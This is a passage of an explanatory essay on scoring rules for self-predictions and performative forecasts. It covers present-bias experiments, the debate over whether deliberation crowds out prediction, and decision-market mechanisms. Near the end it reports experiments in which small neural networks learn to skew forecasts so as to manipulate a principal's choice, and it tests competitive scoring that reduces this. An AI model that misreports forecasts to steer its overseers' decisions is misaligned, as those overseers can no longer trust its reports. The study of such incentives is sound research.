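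But between 27% and 34% also chose to receive the $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Carrera and colleagues found that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. A wish for self-control can't easily explain both. Some people may have misjudged the value of the contracts or felt they ought to accept an offer. Such errors matter more for a yes-or-no choice than for an average price, where they can cancel out. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, 14% will take it.

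The information about past attendance also made people less likely to take a contract to exercise more. That makes sense if the effort of going is uncertain, because a person who knows she will sometimes skip the gym also knows she may lose the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for the benefits of exercise, the contracts left those who took them worse off by an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 at the three thresholds.

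Acland and Levy proposed letting people choose their own attendance target, with a reward for matching it and a penalty for missing it. They expected such contracts to work well because people overestimate how often they will go. The contracts may increase attendance, since people whom Carrera and colleagues assigned the $80 payment for 12 visits made an average of 3.51 more visits over the four weeks. But someone who sets her target too high may incur a penalty she didn't expect.

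### Bonuses for matching a prediction

Other experimenters have paid a fixed bonus when a person's later choice matches her prediction. This can work better than a Brier score if she controls a quantity exactly and knows how she will feel about it. Suppose she would like to do 30 rounds of a dull task, but her later self would choose to do 26. If she predicts 30 and the bonus is too small to make her later self do 30, she does 26 and loses the bonus. She does better to predict the highest number that the bonus will make her later self match. Her prediction is then truthful, and it approaches 26 as the bonus shrinks. A naive person predicts 30 and misses, so the bonus distinguishes naive people from those who foresee their later choices.

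Even a small bonus can noticeably change what someone does, though. If doing three more rounds than she wants costs the later self $0.30, a bonus of $0.30 is just enough to get her to do them. If the cost rises with the square of the number of extra rounds, a bonus of $0.10 still adds 1.7 rounds. And if she is unsure how she will feel, a bonus for an exact match rewards her for predicting the most likely number of rounds rather than the average.

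In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any later date, which implies a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. They also predicted what they would choose when the work became immediate, and mostly failed to foresee the drop. According to an abstract of the paper on Rabin's website, they were aware of only 9–18% of their bias.

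To check for the commitment motive, Augenblick and Rabin randomly varied the accuracy bonus between $0.25 and $8.25 and reminded people of their predictions before they made their final choices. If many people had wanted to use the bonus to push themselves, larger bonuses should have raised both the amount of work they predicted and the amount they did. Augenblick and Rabin found no evidence of either, as we would expect if most people didn't think they needed a push. This is the most direct test among these experiments because the largest bonus was big enough to help motivate people to work.

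### Predicting oneself and predicting others

Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, compared people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about others. In an accounting class, 57 students had to choose a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor by a deadline. An anonymous, unpaid survey asked when they would send it, when their classmates would, or both. On average, they predicted they would send it 22 days before the deadline and their classmates 9 days before. The emails actually arrived an average of 7 days before the deadline.

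A four-week laboratory experiment measured the same difference with paid work. In each one-minute round, participants watched characters appear on a screen and pressed a key whenever they saw an asterisk. They chose how many rounds to do, from 0 to 70, at wages of $0.10 to $0.30 a round. The 198 people who finished the experiment chose about 30 rounds on average when deciding ahead of time, but 26.5 when they had to start at once. They expected almost no drop in their own choices, and expected others to choose about 1.3 to 1.5 fewer rounds, less than half the actual drop.

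Fedyk dealt with the commitment motive by paying for accuracy in only half of the cases, chosen at random, and by keeping the bonus between $0.10 and $0.40. People who were paid for accuracy expected their choices to drop by 0.40 rounds, and people who were not expected a drop of 0.65. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. Someone who foresaw the drop and wanted to push herself to work more would predict more work when she was paid for accuracy. The difference goes in that direction, but it is small compared with the actual drop of more than three rounds. But a bonus of at most $0.40, paid only if the computer selected that decision, may have been too small to tempt many people to use it that way.

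A student forecasting her classmates' behaviour has no commitment motive, since she can't change what they do. A principal who wants to know when students will hand in their work could therefore pay other students to predict it under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The classroom results favour this approach, but the laboratory results suggest that observers need experience of the task. Students have often watched their classmates procrastinate, whereas the laboratory participants had never seen anyone else choose how many asterisks to look for.

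*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found people more aware of their bias in a three-day online experiment. The analysis covered 80 of the 138 people recruited, after excluding incomplete and inconsistent answers. Participants chose 14% fewer transcription tasks for the same day than for a later day, and predicted they would choose 10% fewer. They therefore foresaw most of the bias, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.

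Cerrone and colleagues object that earlier designs assumed the same present bias for money as for effort. They found a clear bias for effort and none on average for money, which people can save or borrow. But that assumption doesn't explain why their participants seemed so much more aware of their bias than those of Augenblick and Rabin, because applying it to their own data made people look even more aware. The shorter period may have made prediction easier, or the participants may have been different.

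Cerrone and colleagues kept the bonus small so that nobody would use it as a commitment device, but tried not to make it so small that people answered carelessly. One randomly chosen prediction earned 20p if it was within two "jobs" (bundles of tasks) of the actual choice. The present bias amounted to only about half a job, so someone unaware of her bias would usually still collect the bonus, and 87% of predictions qualified. The payment discouraged wild guesses but gave people little reason to think hard about the bias that the experiment was measuring. Like Fedyk, Cerrone and colleagues did not remind people of their predictions, because a reminder might prompt them to act consistently.

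### When the question alone changes conduct

People may try to live up to a prediction even when nobody pays them for it. In an experiment reported in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, the psychologist Steven Sherman (1980) asked some people whether they would agree, if asked, to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. About 48% said they would. When the request came a few days later, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't.

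The predictions were much too high compared with what people would have done if nobody had asked. Sherman called such errors self-erasing because making a prediction changed people's behavior, bringing it closer to what they had predicted.

Later studies generally found smaller effects. Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that students were more likely to vote if a researcher had asked whether they expected to, but a larger study by Smith, Gerber and Orlich in 2003 did not reproduce the effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood and colleagues, 2016) pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, or roughly 11 percentage points for something that half of people would do anyway. *The Question-Behavior Effect* (Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) covered only randomised trials of health-related behaviour and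 found an effect of 0.09, or about 4 points. It also found signs that biased methods and unpublished null results had inflated even that figure.

Asking people what they will do, even without paying them for accuracy, can therefore affect what they do. An effect of 4 points would hardly matter in the gym experiments, where people forecast several times as many visits as they made. It could matter more in a study of whether a small bonus changes behavior, unless the people who receive no bonus answer the same questions.

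## Does someone deciding what to do have a probability of doing it?

Paying for a forecast can reveal a belief only if the forecaster has one. A weather forecaster has some view about rain, but a diner who is still choosing between red and white wine may not have a probability of ordering the red. Some philosophers think she doesn't have one while she is choosing, or that she ought not to. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

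*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes the weak thesis that someone facing a choice gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that she gives them no probabilities at all. Other people may still have probabilities for what she will do, and so may she once she has decided. If the strong thesis is right, she has no probability to report when a principal asks how likely she is to do something she is still deciding about.

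### Spohn's argument from betting

Decision theorists often define probabilities through bets. If 45 is the price at which someone would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.45, which is also her probability of rain under this definition. In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that the definition fails when people bet on their own acts.

Suppose a woman is choosing between going to a concert and staying home, and staying home is worth 4 more to her. Someone then offers her bets that pay a prize if she goes.

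| Price of the bet | Prize if she goes | Price ÷ prize | Net gain if she wins | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | Buys the bet and goes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | Refuses and stays home |
| 45 | 50 | 0.90 | 5 | Buys the bet and goes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | Refuses and stays home |

The prices and prizes in the first two rows are Rabinowicz's. She buys a bet whenever the net gain is more than 4, because she can then make sure of winning it. Her choices are therefore consistent, but they would not be if these were bets on rain. Buying the third bet would then show that she thought rain at least 90% likely, and refusing the fourth would show that she thought it at most 25% likely. Her bets measure how strongly she prefers to stay home, and buying one changes what she does.

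Rabinowicz points out that this reasoning assumes she is certain to go once she has bought the bet. If she might stay home anyway, the price matters. The third bet leaves her 1 better off if she goes and 45 worse off if she doesn't, so she should buy it only if she is more than about 98% sure of going. Spohn can't assume this certainty, because it is the kind of self-knowledge that even the weak thesis rules out.

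Rabinowicz therefore restates the argument without it. A generous bet makes her more likely to go, and she knows this, so the offer changes any probability she had. Her betting rate then can't measure the probability she had before the offer, as it is supposed to. Rabinowicz accepts that, on the betting definition, people have no probabilities for the options they are choosing between.

### Levi's argument from open options

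Levi's argument, which he first gave in 1989, starts from the premise that someone can only choose between things that, as far as she knows, she might do. If she is certain she won't have coffee, then coffee is no longer one of her options.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) restates the rest of the argument. Suppose tea is worth 5 to someone and coffee is worth 3, and she can buy a bet that pays 10 if she has tea. If the bet is priced at 9, her best plan is to buy it and have tea, which nets her 6. Compared with having tea without the bet, this plan leaves her better off at any price below 10 and no worse off at 10. Her fair price is therefore 10 and her betting rate is 1. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain to have tea, so she can't choose coffee and has nothing to decide.

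The same reasoning applies to any choice, so the only options open to anyone would be those that a theory of rational choice approves, and the theory would never rule out any of them. Levi thinks such a theory must sometimes rule out something a person could have done, so he concludes that people should not assign probabilities to their own options.

Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she might fail to change lanes. Likewise, the tea drinker would pay 10 for the bet only if she were sure of having the tea. Levi answers that she can choose the tea and the bet in a single decision, so she would have no doubt about the tea. This seems right, but it means that her price of 10 reflects what she has just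 decided, not how likely she thought tea was before deciding.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects to other steps. Someone can be sure she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, because that is what she is deliberating to find out. Levi's example avoids this objection only because the woman already knows she prefers tea. Hájek also denies that being certain you won't take an option makes it unavailable. A diner can be certain she won't drink a shot of petrol and still be able to drink it. This second objection is stronger because it applies even to someone who knows what she prefers. If it is right, a theory of rational choice can rule out options she is certain she won't take, so the theory doesn't become empty.

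### Probabilities without betting rates

Rabinowicz and Hájek both reject the premise that a probability must be a betting rate. In Hájek's example, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had bet a million dollars on it, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. He would therefore be wary of the bet, even though he was confident before anyone offered it.

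This reply succeeds against both betting arguments, since they need the premise. Levi says he always meant his argument to depend on that premise. He accepts that people may assign probabilities to their options, but thinks such probabilities are useless for deciding and shouldn't be used to work out what a bet is worth.

The reply doesn't help a principal who wants to pay an agent for accurate predictions. A proper scoring rule offers the agent a menu of bets, so if bets can't measure the probability of a free choice, a scoring rule can't measure it either.

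Rabinowicz describes another kind of bet that might do better. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she will go to the concert. She agrees to trade a ticket that pays 100 if she goes, at a price of 70, without knowing whether she will buy or sell it or how likely each is. At that price, buying and selling are each worth 0 to her on average. At any other price, one of them would lose her money on average, so if she judges the offer by the less favourable side, she will accept only 70. Rabinowicz argues that the deal gives her no new reason to go or stay home, because she doesn't know whether she will be the buyer or the seller.

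He admits that even a slight hunch about the side would give her a reason. But even without a hunch, she has a reason to go if she judges her evening in the same cautious way. If she goes, her worst case is having sold the ticket for 70 and having to pay out 100, a loss of 30. If she stays home, her worst case is having bought the ticket, a loss of 70. By that standard she is 40 better off going, which is exactly the incentive that the mayor's rule gives someone who reports 0.7. Tossing a fair coin to decide the side would remove this incentive, but the deal would then be worth 0 on average at every price, so we would learn nothing from her willingness to accept it.

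### What would the probability be for?

Spohn also has an argument that doesn't mention bets. He says that probabilities for acts play no role in decisions, because people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. He concludes that there is no reason to suppose people have such probabilities.

Rabinowicz answers that a probability can be useless for a decision without doing any harm. Someone may have had good evidence yesterday that she would probably go to the concert, and starting to think today about whether to go gives her no reason to discard it. The probability may even save her time, since an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose deserves little thought. Hájek gives the example of someone choosing between two job offers. If one university offers her another $10,000, it is natural for her to think she is now more likely to go there, even though she hasn't decided.

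In some cases the probability also affects which option looks best. In a well-known puzzle, a man must choose between two cities and believes that Death, who is good at predicting people, is waiting for him in one of them. As he leans towards the first city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which gives him a reason to go to the second. Leaning towards the second gives him the same reason to go to the first. The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a general theory of this process, in which people keep revising the probabilities of their options until they settle. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, remarks that the process of deliberation has had only a minor role in modern theories of rational choice. Spohn, in a comment that Rabinowicz quotes, accepts that decision theory is an inadequate theory of deliberation, but says that it was never meant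 to be one. That is a fair answer to the point about saving time, but it is less convincing in the Death puzzle, where the man can't compare the two cities without some view about which he will choose.

In 2002, the philosopher James Joyce argued that someone deciding what to do can have a probability of doing it. He rejected the premise that she can't predict whether she will do something while seeing herself as free to do it. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes his model. As someone deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks compared with the alternatives. When she becomes certain, she has decided. Her belief about her own decision helps to make itself true and so provides its own evidence, which is why it isn't wishful thinking.

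Joyce shows that someone can have a changing probability for an act while still regarding the act as up to her. But he agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that ordinary bets can't measure these probabilities. In 2007 he added that someone who is deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. A probability of 0.6 halfway through a decision therefore describes how strongly she is leaning toward the act, and it need not match how often people like her choose it.

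Predictions can also defeat themselves. Suppose someone enjoys doing the opposite of whatever he is told he will do, even when the prediction is his own. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that it isn't always possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about him and even if he doesn't choose at random. But enough money could make the contrarian predictable. Under the mayor's rule, he earns 100 by predicting an act and then doing it. If he says he is slightly more likely to go to the gym than to stay home, and then stays home, he earns almost 75. So he will do as he predicted if defying his own prediction is worth less than 25 to him and he has no other preference between going and staying home.

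### How much of the dispute is about words?

Liu and Price argue that Levi and Joyce disagree mostly about terms. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey defined degrees of belief through choices between gambles. By that definition, someone considering an act has no degree of belief about whether she will do it, because a bet on the act is just an extra reward for doing it. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, so by Joyce's definition she does have one. Levi and Joyce agree that she settles the question by making up her mind and doesn't need evidence to find out what she will do.

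Liu and Price reject an assumption both sides share, that "probability" has a single meaning here. They imagine a digital assistant that uses its owner's purchases and restaurant bookings to predict his choices. If we count the owner and the assistant as one agent, that agent has a probability for what the owner is about to do, even if the owner alone has none.

They trace the point of agreement to what philosophers call transparency. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she normally thinks about the weather, not her own mind. Similarly, if you ask what she is going to do now, she thinks about what is worth doing. *Heart of DARCness* (2019) develops this into a defence of what they think is right in Levi's slogan.

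This account works well for Joyce, but less well for Hájek. He thinks a person's past choices in similar situations are still evidence about what she will do now, and that she has better evidence than onlookers because she can also feel which way she is leaning. Liu and Price think she has set such evidence aside by starting to deliberate. They would disagree about this even if everyone used the word "probability" in the same way.

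Hájek is more convincing on whether someone has evidence about what she will do than on whether she should use it, since her past is still evidence after she starts thinking about a choice. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, complains that he overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks. According to her, its supporters hold that it is irrational for someone who is deliberating to take into account what she is likely to do. Someone could accept this and still have a probability that she doesn't use in deliberating.

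A more recent paper, *Prediction and Decision* (2026), argues that predicting and deciding are different even though both leave a person with a view of her future. A decision rests on reasons for acting, and a prediction rests on evidence. In the paper's example, neuroscientists control a volunteer's thoughts through a chip in her brain. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She can then predict the walk without having decided to take it. The example supports a distinction between the two views, but it doesn't show that holding both at once is impossible.

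### Later choices, and choices that can fail

Most supporters of the strong thesis apply it only to the choice someone is making now. Levi says that a person deciding now can predict her own later choices as she would predict other people's. Ramsey also allowed that people can ask of their future selves, "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

Sometimes people can't choose well without predicting their own actions. Rabinowicz describes a game in which the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 9. If she continues, the second player chooses whether to continue. If he does, she makes one last choice, and the right one gives both players 10. In every other case they get nothing. Even if she is certain that the second player will continue, she should continue only if she is more than 90% sure that she will make the right choice at the end.

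*Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against a blanket ban on using predictions about one's own actions when deciding what to do. For example, someone who expects to give up exercise by March has a reason not to buy a year's gym membership. It adds that what she would do if she were fully rational and strong-willed is still relevant to her decision, so she can't simply treat her expected weakness as a fact about the world.

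Bets can also interfere with later choices, because someone who has bet on going to the gym tomorrow has a new reason to go. Rabinowicz considers an imaginary remedy in which the bettor forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, but it remains in force. If the gym-goer who wakes up fresh seven days in ten forgets both her forecast and the payment, she will go only on fresh days, so she earns the most by reporting 0.7, as a weather forecaster would. This also removes the commitment motive, because she can't use a forecast she will forget to push herself to go. Forgetting doesn't help if she makes the choice at the same time as the bet, because she has no time to forget.

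A choice can also fail to produce the result that someone wants. Supporters of the strong thesis don't object to her predicting how well her decision will work out. But if she hasn't decided yet, the thesis also covers any result that depends on her decision. Suppose a sales manager has a 0.8 chance of reaching a target if she runs a promotion and a 0.5 chance if she doesn't. If she says that her overall chance is 0.68, anyone can work out that she gives the promotion a probability of

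(0.68 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6.

So if she has no probability for running the promotion, she has none for reaching the target either. She still knows her chances of reaching it under each plan, and once she has chosen the promotion, she can report 0.8.

### What the payment schemes need

The theory of scoring rules for self-predictions requires only the probability that goes with each plan. The agent chooses the best plan and reports its probability. She never needs a probability for choosing one plan over another, so Spohn and Levi could accept the theory. They doubt that bets measure beliefs because a score changes the act it scores, whereas a principal would treat that change as a side effect to limit or use.

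The same is true of most schemes that companies and governments use. Weitzman's factory manager chooses her target, and how hard she plans to work, based on what might happen to output. A student who rates her confidence in an answer has already written it down but doesn't know whether it is right. In the experiments on present bias, people do predict their own choices, but these are choices they will make later. Those predictions make sense even on Levi's view, although the payment may still affect the choice.

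The strong thesis creates a problem when a principal asks an agent how likely she is to make a choice that she is making now and that is entirely up to her. Under the Brier score, a gym-goer who doesn't care whether she exercises will decide at once and report 0 or 1, so the principal doesn't learn how likely the gym-goer was to go before anyone offered to pay her. Her past attendance would be a better guide, because the payment can't change it.

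## What happens when the forecast changes the outcome through other people?

A newspaper that predicts a bank run may cause one, because readers who believe the prediction will withdraw their money. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. As with a self-prediction, the true probability depends on the report r, so we can again write it as f(r). But here f describes how the readers react, and they don't care about the forecaster's score.

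Suppose the newspaper pays its forecaster the Brier score, and the probability of a run after she reports r is

f(r) = 0.42 + 0.3r.

The only fixed point is 0.6, where her report equals the resulting probability. Reporting 0.6 earns her 0.76 on average. If she reports 0.675 instead, the probability rises to 0.6225 and she expects 0.76225, the most any report can earn. Her best forecast is therefore about five percentage points higher than the probability it produces. The higher report makes the run slightly more predictable, which raises her expected payment by 0.0050, while the error in her forecast lowers it by 0.0028.

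Suppose instead that the agent controls the event herself. Without payment she would choose a probability of 0.57, and her action cost is (k/2)(p − 0.57)², with k = 6.67. She responds to her own reports according to the same f(r), but her best report is 0.6, which matches the actual probability. She too could raise her score by 0.00225 by reporting 0.675, but her action cost would rise by 0.0062. The newspaper's forecaster gets the higher score without an action cost, because that cost falls on the readers, whose actions change the outcome.

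For her, the term that vanished in the earlier envelope argument remains, and the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).

Under the Brier score, the right side is f′(r) × (r − 0.5), which is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525 in the example. Smaller payments don't help, because they reduce G′ and G″ in the same proportion.

If people react against the forecast, the error reverses direction. With f(r) = 0.78 − 0.3r, the fixed point is still 0.6, but the best report is about 0.58, because a lower report makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

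### How wrong the best forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report has zero probability of being both honest and strictly between 0 and 1. A best report strictly between 0 and 1 can be honest only if f′(r)G′(r) is zero at the fixed point, which would be a coincidence.

They also bound the error. Let L be the most that the true probability can move per unit change in the report. The error is at most L times the absolute value of G′/G″, and if L is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most that bound divided by 1 − L. The bank example reaches both bounds, with an error of 0.0525 and a distance of 0.075. Under the Brier score, the error is at most L/2.

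In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line reactions, the largest errors matched this limit for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, partly because the true probability followed the report more closely. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the reported and true probabilities were 0.10 apart on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps. Since the reactions were random, we can't infer from this result how strongly real people respond to forecasts.

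A forecast may also have several fixed points. In an example from the same paper, the true probability of a bank run matches the newspaper's forecast if that forecast is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected score is 0.91 if she reports either 0.1 or 0.9. But she does best by reporting that a run is certain, which makes its true probability 0.946 and gives her an expected score of 0.946.

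### Rules that shrink the error

Since the error depends on G′/G″, a principal can reduce it by choosing a score curve whose slope grows quickly relative to the slope's own size. If the slope is e^(Kr), the ratio is 1/K everywhere. With K = 30, the forecaster in the first example reports 0.614 and the true probability is 0.604. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules to prove that, with two outcomes and a known limit on L, the principal can make the error as small as she likes.

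This guarantee makes the stakes very uneven. At K = 30, a small misreport reduces the forecaster's expected reward about 150 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. The loss is about three million times as large at 3/4 as at 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. A person would have little reason to think carefully about events where the stakes are low, and a model trained on such a rule might predict them badly.

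If there are several fixed points, the rule also makes the forecaster prefer some to others. The exponential rule pays more for higher probabilities, so she prefers the fixed point where the chance of a run is 0.9. Under a mirror-image rule, which always pays her more if there is no run, she prefers the one at 0.1.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction with a given L. When L is small, the principal must accept an error at least proportional to L. She can do better only if she knows more about how people react or changes what the forecaster tries to maximise.

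For a computer model, the training method can make that change. Suppose a developer repeatedly fits the model to the outcomes that followed its last forecast. Starting from 0.675, its forecasts in the first example would be 0.6225, 0.607, 0.602 and so on, approaching 0.6. Each round treats the outcomes as fixed, so training doesn't reward the model for changing them.

### Auditing the forecaster

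A principal can also punish manipulation directly. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers an expert who faces an audit. The chance of failing it grows with the squared gap between the expert's report and p, the probability the event would have if the forecast had no influence.

In one of Chan's two models, the true probability drifts towards the forecast. The bank example fits this model, with p = 0.6 and a drift of 30%. If the chance of being caught in a lie is (r − p)², a fine as large as the full range of the Brier score lowers the best report from 0.675 to 0.621, and a fine ten times larger lowers it to 0.603. No finite fine brings it to 0.6, because the gain from a small lie is proportional to its size, while the chance of being caught is proportional to the square of its size.

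Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary and keeping the audit. The expert then gains nothing by influencing the event, and reports p to avoid the fine. But this assumes that the auditor can detect any departure from p, and an auditor who knew that much would hardly need the forecast. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

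Reporting p is not always accurate, either. In Chan's other model, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. If the candidate would otherwise have a 0.9 chance, announcing 0.9 lowers it to 0.644. A forecast of about 0.777 would match the candidate's chance after the announcement, but the audit would penalize it.

### Paying only for accuracy

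The forecasters in these examples manipulate the event because the Brier score rewards predictability as well as accuracy. Boeken and colleagues show how to remove the reward for predictability when the principal can observe several independent outcomes under the same forecast. If the event happens in a share s of n cases, the forecaster pays a penalty of

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term offsets the part of the squared error that comes from chance. On average, only (r − f(r))² remains, which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The method needs at least two outcomes, so it can't score a forecast of a single bank run.

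Boeken and colleagues don't study self-predictions, but the formula usefully limits how much people can gain by matching their behavior to their forecasts. Suppose a gym-goer forecasts the share of days on which she will go. If she behaves as she would without payment, and her days are independent, an honest forecast has an average penalty of zero. She can do better by making sure she goes exactly as often as she forecast. If she forecasts 0.7 for ten days and goes exactly seven times, she receives 0.023. But the formula never pays more than 1/(4(n − 1)), which is 0.028 for ten days and 0.0025 for a hundred. Under the Brier score for a single visit, she could gain up to 0.25 by deciding firmly whether to go.

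A false forecast still reduces her pay by the square of its error, so she has an incentive to be honest but almost none to change her conduct. The earlier result that every strictly proper rule affects conduct doesn't apply here, because it concerned a single outcome. However, if she tends to be tired for a week at a time, her days aren't independent and the correction for chance is too small.

### Forecasting what follows from each response

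Sometimes no single forecast can be right. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the authorities impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid outbreak is above 1/2. An outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast above 1/2 therefore prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 1/2 or below leads to one.

The forecaster can avoid the problem by making two conditional forecasts, a probability of 0 with distancing and 1 without it. Both are correct whatever the authorities do. Suppose we know only which things influence which, and not how. Boeken and colleagues prove that we can then be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the conditions it names. If people also stay home because they heard the forecast, specifying the official policy isn't enough.

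But the principal can test only the forecast for the action she takes. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients have a 10% chance of surviving with ordinary care and an 80% chance with extra care. Suppose the unit asks a forecaster for both probabilities, pays her by the Brier score, and chooses whichever treatment looks better. If she reports honestly, the patients get extra care and her expected score is 0.84. If she claims that only 5% would survive with extra care, they get ordinary care, so the unit tests only her accurate 10% forecast and her expected score is 0.91.

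Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes symmetrically can guarantee both the best decision and an honest forecast of its result. The forecaster in effect chooses the action, and under a symmetric rule earns as much for correctly predicting a patient's certain death as for correctly predicting certain survival.

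The aligned Brier score from the product-launch example corrects the decision, because an honest forecast then earns 0.64 with extra care and 0.01 without it. But she could report any chance of survival below 80% for ordinary care without changing the decision or her pay. Boeken and colleagues extend another of Othman and Sandholm's results to show that, if the principal always takes the action that looks best, no rule can make the forecaster strictly better off for being honest about the other actions.

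### Taking a worse action on purpose

The principal could test every forecast by choosing at random. In 2011 Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed taking the action that looks best most of the time, taking every other action with some small probability, and dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. If the unit gives extra care to 99% of these patients, it multiplies the forecaster's score by 100 whenever it gives ordinary care. On average, she is then paid as if the unit had tested both forecasts, and her report no longer affects which forecasts count.

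*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates their theorem that a market for such forecasts is strictly proper only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The hospital would therefore sometimes have to withhold treatment it believes would save lives. Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking very bad actions at random, and notes that rare actions also require a very large amount of training data. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes mechanisms meant to avoid the losses from choosing inferior actions.

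The creditworthiness paper gets a similar effect without a lottery. Its agents report without seeing one another's reports. Under the paper's assumptions about what they know, each agent thinks any decision is possible, so each has a reason to be honest even though the reports fully determine the decision.

### Paying for good decisions

If the hospital doesn't want to randomise, it can pay the forecaster according to how well the patients do. But Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that with more than two possible outcomes, such payments can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value.

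They also conclude that a payment rule that works whatever the experts might know must pay two experts the same if their evidence implies the same expected value. This holds even if one expert's evidence overturns the principal's plan and the other's merely confirms it. To reward useful knowledge, the principal has to estimate in advance what each expert's information is likely to be worth.

A principal who knows a minimum gap between the actions' expected utilities can learn more than the expected value. Boeken and colleagues suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than a known amount Δ. The principal can then pay the utility of the outcome plus Δ times a proper score that also lies between 0 and 1. The added score gives the forecaster a reason to report every probability for the chosen action, but is too small to make her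 recommend a worse one. In the hospital example, where the two treatments differ by 0.7 in the chance of survival, the added score could be quite large.

The principal can also divide the work between experts. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, one expert knows which action is best, and another knows the outcome probabilities. The principal follows the first expert's recommendation and pays that expert in proportion to the result. The second expert can't overrule the recommendation, so the principal can safely use the ordinary Brier score for that expert's forecasts of the outcome.

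### Scoring forecasters against one another

Hudson's scheme gets an honest forecast for the best action without requiring the principal to put a value on outcomes. Two or more forecasters predict the result of every action. Each receives a proper score for the action taken, minus the others' average score. An easy-to-predict action raises every forecaster's score equally, so none of them gains when it is chosen.

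When forecasters disagree about an action, the principal believes the most favourable forecast and takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action she would have chosen with full information, and all forecasts for that action are honest.

The hospital example, with forecasts scored by the Brier score, shows why. If both forecasters say that 5% of patients would survive with extra care, the patients get ordinary care, and each forecaster earns nothing relative to the other. Either could switch to the true figure, 80%. The hospital would believe the higher figure and give the extra care, and the honest forecaster would gain 0.56 at the other's expense. If one forecaster instead falsely claimed that 90% would survive with ordinary care, the hospital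 would give ordinary care, and the results would show that the claim was false.

Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition can work for every principal's preferences. The principal can ask about groups of actions and keep halving the list, instead of comparing every action separately. The main assumption is that all the forecasters know the true probabilities for each action. Hudson leaves forecasters with different information for future work.

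Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. During training, the networks could learn from how their forecasts affected the principal's choice, which gave them a direct incentive to manipulate it. When networks were trained only for their own accuracy, their forecasts became more accurate for the action the principal took but less accurate across all the actions, and the principal's gains levelled off early. When each network competed against a copy of itself or a slightly altered version, its forecasts improved for all actions and the principal did better.

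In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Making them compete against slightly altered versions of themselves reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive for it. The simulated principal usually chose at random, with better actions more likely, so the main experiments don't test what happens when she always takes the best-looking action. Results were similar when the worse half of the actions was excluded.

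### When one of the forecasters is the actor

Hudson's theorem takes the probabilities for each action as fixed. An agent who forecasts her own conduct can change them after everyone has reported, so the theorem doesn't cover her. To see what happens, suppose a gym-goer and her friend both forecast whether she will go, and each receives the Brier score minus the other's. If the friend reports r₂ and she truthfully reports p, she expects

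(p − r₂)².

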